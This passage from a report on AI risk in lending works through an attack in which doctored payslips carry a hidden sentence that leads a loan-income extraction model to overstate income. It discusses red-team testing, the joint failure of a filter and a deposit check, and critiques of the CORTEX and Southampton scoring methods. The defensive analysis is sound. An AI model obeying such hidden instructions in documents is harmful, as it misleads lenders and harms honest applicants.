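The lender can derive the limit from the loss it will accept. If it receives 500 hostile applications a year and loses $8,000 on each bad loan, a maximum annual loss of $40,000 allows five extra loans, or 10 per 1,000 doctored payslips. Without controls, the system approves 60 extra loans per 1,000 and fails. The deposit check reduces this to 6, which passes, but not by a safe margin, because a result of 6 in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 13. If a test of 3,000 pairs produced 18 extra approvals, the upper end of the plausible range would be just below 10 per 1,000.

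Some of the test applicants should have staged salary payments, because otherwise the deposit check will look perfect. The lender should also run the filter and the deposit check separately on the 100 payslips that fool the unprotected model. If the filter misses 40 and the check misses 10, about 4 payslips should get past both if their failures are independent. If both miss the same 9 or 10, the lender should not multiply their failure rates. To make the test adaptive, the lender should give a tester who sees only approvals and refusals time to rewrite the hidden sentence.

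### Scoring the same risks with CORTEX

A lender without figures for such a calculation could turn to a published scoring method. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group has a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database, and an impact *I* from 1 to 5, based on the severity of the harm, who is exposed and the legal consequences. The method combines them as

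*U* = 1 − e^(−3 × (*L*/5) × (*I*/5)).

The final score adds five ratings between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*.

*C* is the social sensitivity of the use, *G* the level of regulation, *T* the technical exposure, *E* the exposure of the deployment, and *R* the risk that remains after safeguards. An organisation can change these default weights. A score of 0.85 or more is "critical", 0.70 to 0.84 "high", 0.50 to 0.69 "moderate", 0.30 to 0.49 "low", and anything less "minimal".

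Muhammad and colleagues give no default ratings for credit scoring. The nearest system on their list is a recruitment algorithm, with ratings of 0.85, 0.90, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.75. Those ratings give the lender the following scores:

| Attack | *L* | *I* | *U* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5 | 4 | 0.909 | 0.848 |
| Training data poisoning | 4 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.848 |
| Adversarial input (evasion) | 2 | 4 | 0.617 | 0.746 |

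A score of 0.848 falls in the gap between "high" and "critical". More seriously, the deposit check hardly changes the score. If the check lowered *R* from 0.75 to 0.40, the score for prompt injection would fall to 0.796. Even with *R* at zero, it would be 0.736. The lender would have cut its expected loss by 90% or more, but the risk would still be rated "high". The lender's own test results don't affect *L* either, because *L* comes from the incident database.

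The low end of the scale has a similar problem. The ratings count towards the score even when *L* is zero, so Muhammad and colleagues give two groups of vulnerabilities with zero likelihood a score of 0.438 for a general chatbot. With the lender's ratings, an attack with zero likelihood would score 0.53, or "moderate". The lowest values in the published default ranges add up to 0.35, so nothing scored within those ranges could be "minimal".

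The description also doesn't match the formula in places. *U* rises more slowly as *L* × *I* grows, although Muhammad and colleagues write that severe combinations of likelihood and impact escalate disproportionately. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. Under the formula, lowering *R* from 0.60 to 0.55 lowers one score by 0.0075, but they report that it raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03.

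Muhammad and colleagues validate their scores with a simulation that varies the inputs at random around the chosen values. The original score for prompt injection in the chatbot was 0.756, and the simulation gave a median of 0.755 and a 90th percentile of 0.771. Small changes in the inputs therefore make small changes in the score, which follows from the formula. The simulation doesn't test whether systems with higher scores suffer more harm. They acknowledge that incident databases miss many events and that impact ratings rely on expert judgement, and they leave scoring several models together to future work.

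CORTEX could still help a lender draw up a first list of risks, since its 29 groups cover failures that a security team might forget. The lender should not use the scores to choose between the filter and the deposit check.

### Scoring them with executable rules

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* describes a University of Southampton method that starts from evidence of controls rather than from past incidents. An assessor inspects files such as configurations, scan reports and security policies, and scores up to 62 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A program then calculates how feasible each ATLAS technique is.

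For each ATLAS mitigation, the organisation specifies a set of mandatory controls, *A*, and a set of alternatives, *B*. The strength of the mitigation is

*μ* = min(lowest score in *A*, highest score in *B*),

where an empty set counts as 3. The organisation also divides the mitigations for each technique into core and optional ones. The feasibility *F* of the technique is the first of these levels whose condition holds:

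- 3 if any core mitigation has strength 0;
- 2 if any core mitigation has strength 1, or any optional one has strength 0;
- 1 if any core mitigation has strength 2, or any optional one has strength 1;
- 0 otherwise.

The program reports *F* beside an impact level from 0 to 3, which the system's owner supplies. Neither number is a probability.

Suppose the lender has the deposit check, scored 3, but no filter, scored 0, and both controls belong to the only core mitigation for indirect prompt injection. Listing both as mandatory gives a *μ* of 0 and an *F* of 3, the worst level, while listing them as alternatives gives a *μ* of 3 and an *F* of 0, the best. The system, the evidence and the expected loss of $24,000 are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a judgement the lender made before running the program.

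The Southampton researchers found the same sensitivity in their own tests. They assessed five open-source AI projects against 54 ATLAS techniques, using the 15 controls that an outsider could check in public files. When they treated every control as mandatory, all 54 techniques were at level 3 in every project, and raising eight controls to the top score changed nothing. Under their standard mapping, raising the same eight controls lowered the total of *F* × impact by 7% to 18%, although each project still had at least one technique at level 3.

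They also made real changes to copies of two of the projects, adding an automatic inventory of software components and a code scanner. In each project, one technique out of 54 improved, which is a small effect but one that anyone can trace to particular files.

The formal verification is stronger than anything in CORTEX, though narrow. A solver checked 302 statements about the rules and found no counterexample. Among other things, this proves that every possible set of scores gives a result, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. It doesn't show that a technique at level 0 is hard to carry out. The human scoring is also less exact than the word "deterministic" suggests. Two assessors gave the same score in only 18 of 30 cases, although they differed by more than one level only once.

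For the lender, the main gap is in the list of controls. The list includes filters for an LLM's inputs and outputs and a group of controls for image models, but nothing specific to models that score rows of data, and no comparison of an LLM's answer with an independent source. The lender could add the deposit check to the list. This would help it show an auditor what had changed since the last review, but it would still need the end-to-end test to find out whether the check worked.

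### Sending the register to three readers

The lender can now draw on the register for its US model inventory, an examiner's questions about generative AI and the EU technical file.

| Register field | US model inventory | Examiner's questions on generative AI | EU technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component, purpose and owner | Yes, for the scoring model | Yes, for the LLMs | Yes |
| Connections between models | Yes, as dependencies | Probably | Yes |
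| Data and systems the model can reach | Partly, as model inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Controls | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of each model | Usually a link to the validation report | Yes | Yes, signed and dated |
| Human approval, suspension and reversal | Not usually | Yes | Yes, for human oversight |
| End-to-end attack test | No | Not by name | Not by name |
| Attack ID and edition | No | No | No |
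| Hostile share and expected loss | No | No | No |
| Chance that two controls fail together | No | No | No |

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies let each bank choose the fields in its model inventory, so the inventory column is a matter of judgement. Because their April guidance excludes the extraction model, the lender could connect the two models by entering the same reference number from the register in both the model inventory and its generative AI records.

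Examiners will probably want more detail about what each LLM may do. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli that banks should record each tool's authorised purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take alone and the decisions that need human approval. The firm also suggests testing whether instructions embedded in content can manipulate an agent. The payslip attack manipulates the extraction model in this way, although a bank might not think of that model as an agent. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds records that would let the bank reconstruct significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing the harm.

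Those records also matter for honest applicants. US lenders have to give reasons for a refusal in an adverse action notice. If the extraction model misreads an income of $5,000 as $500 and the lender refuses the loan, "insufficient income" would be a false reason. According to Legal 500, the OCC's framework considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such notices. After an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have the remedy independently verified. The lender could do this only if it had stored the model version and extracted income for every application, including the refusals.

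No recipient specifically asks for the attack IDs, the expected loss or the chance that two controls fail together. An examiner or an EU authority would probably accept them as supporting evidence, but a lender that built its register only from official requests would leave them out. The lender would then have no record of why it chose the deposit check over the filter, and the next manager might reverse the decision to save on reviews.

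The hostile share is the hardest of these fields to fill in, but the lender already has some evidence in its stored payslips, which it can search for text that is in the file but doesn't appear on the page. The search would also find failed attempts, which never show up as losses. Some payroll software may leave harmless hidden text in its files, so someone would have to read the matches. Finding no matches in 100,000 files would suggest a hostile share well below 0.12%, the level at which the deposit check pays for itself on this attack alone.
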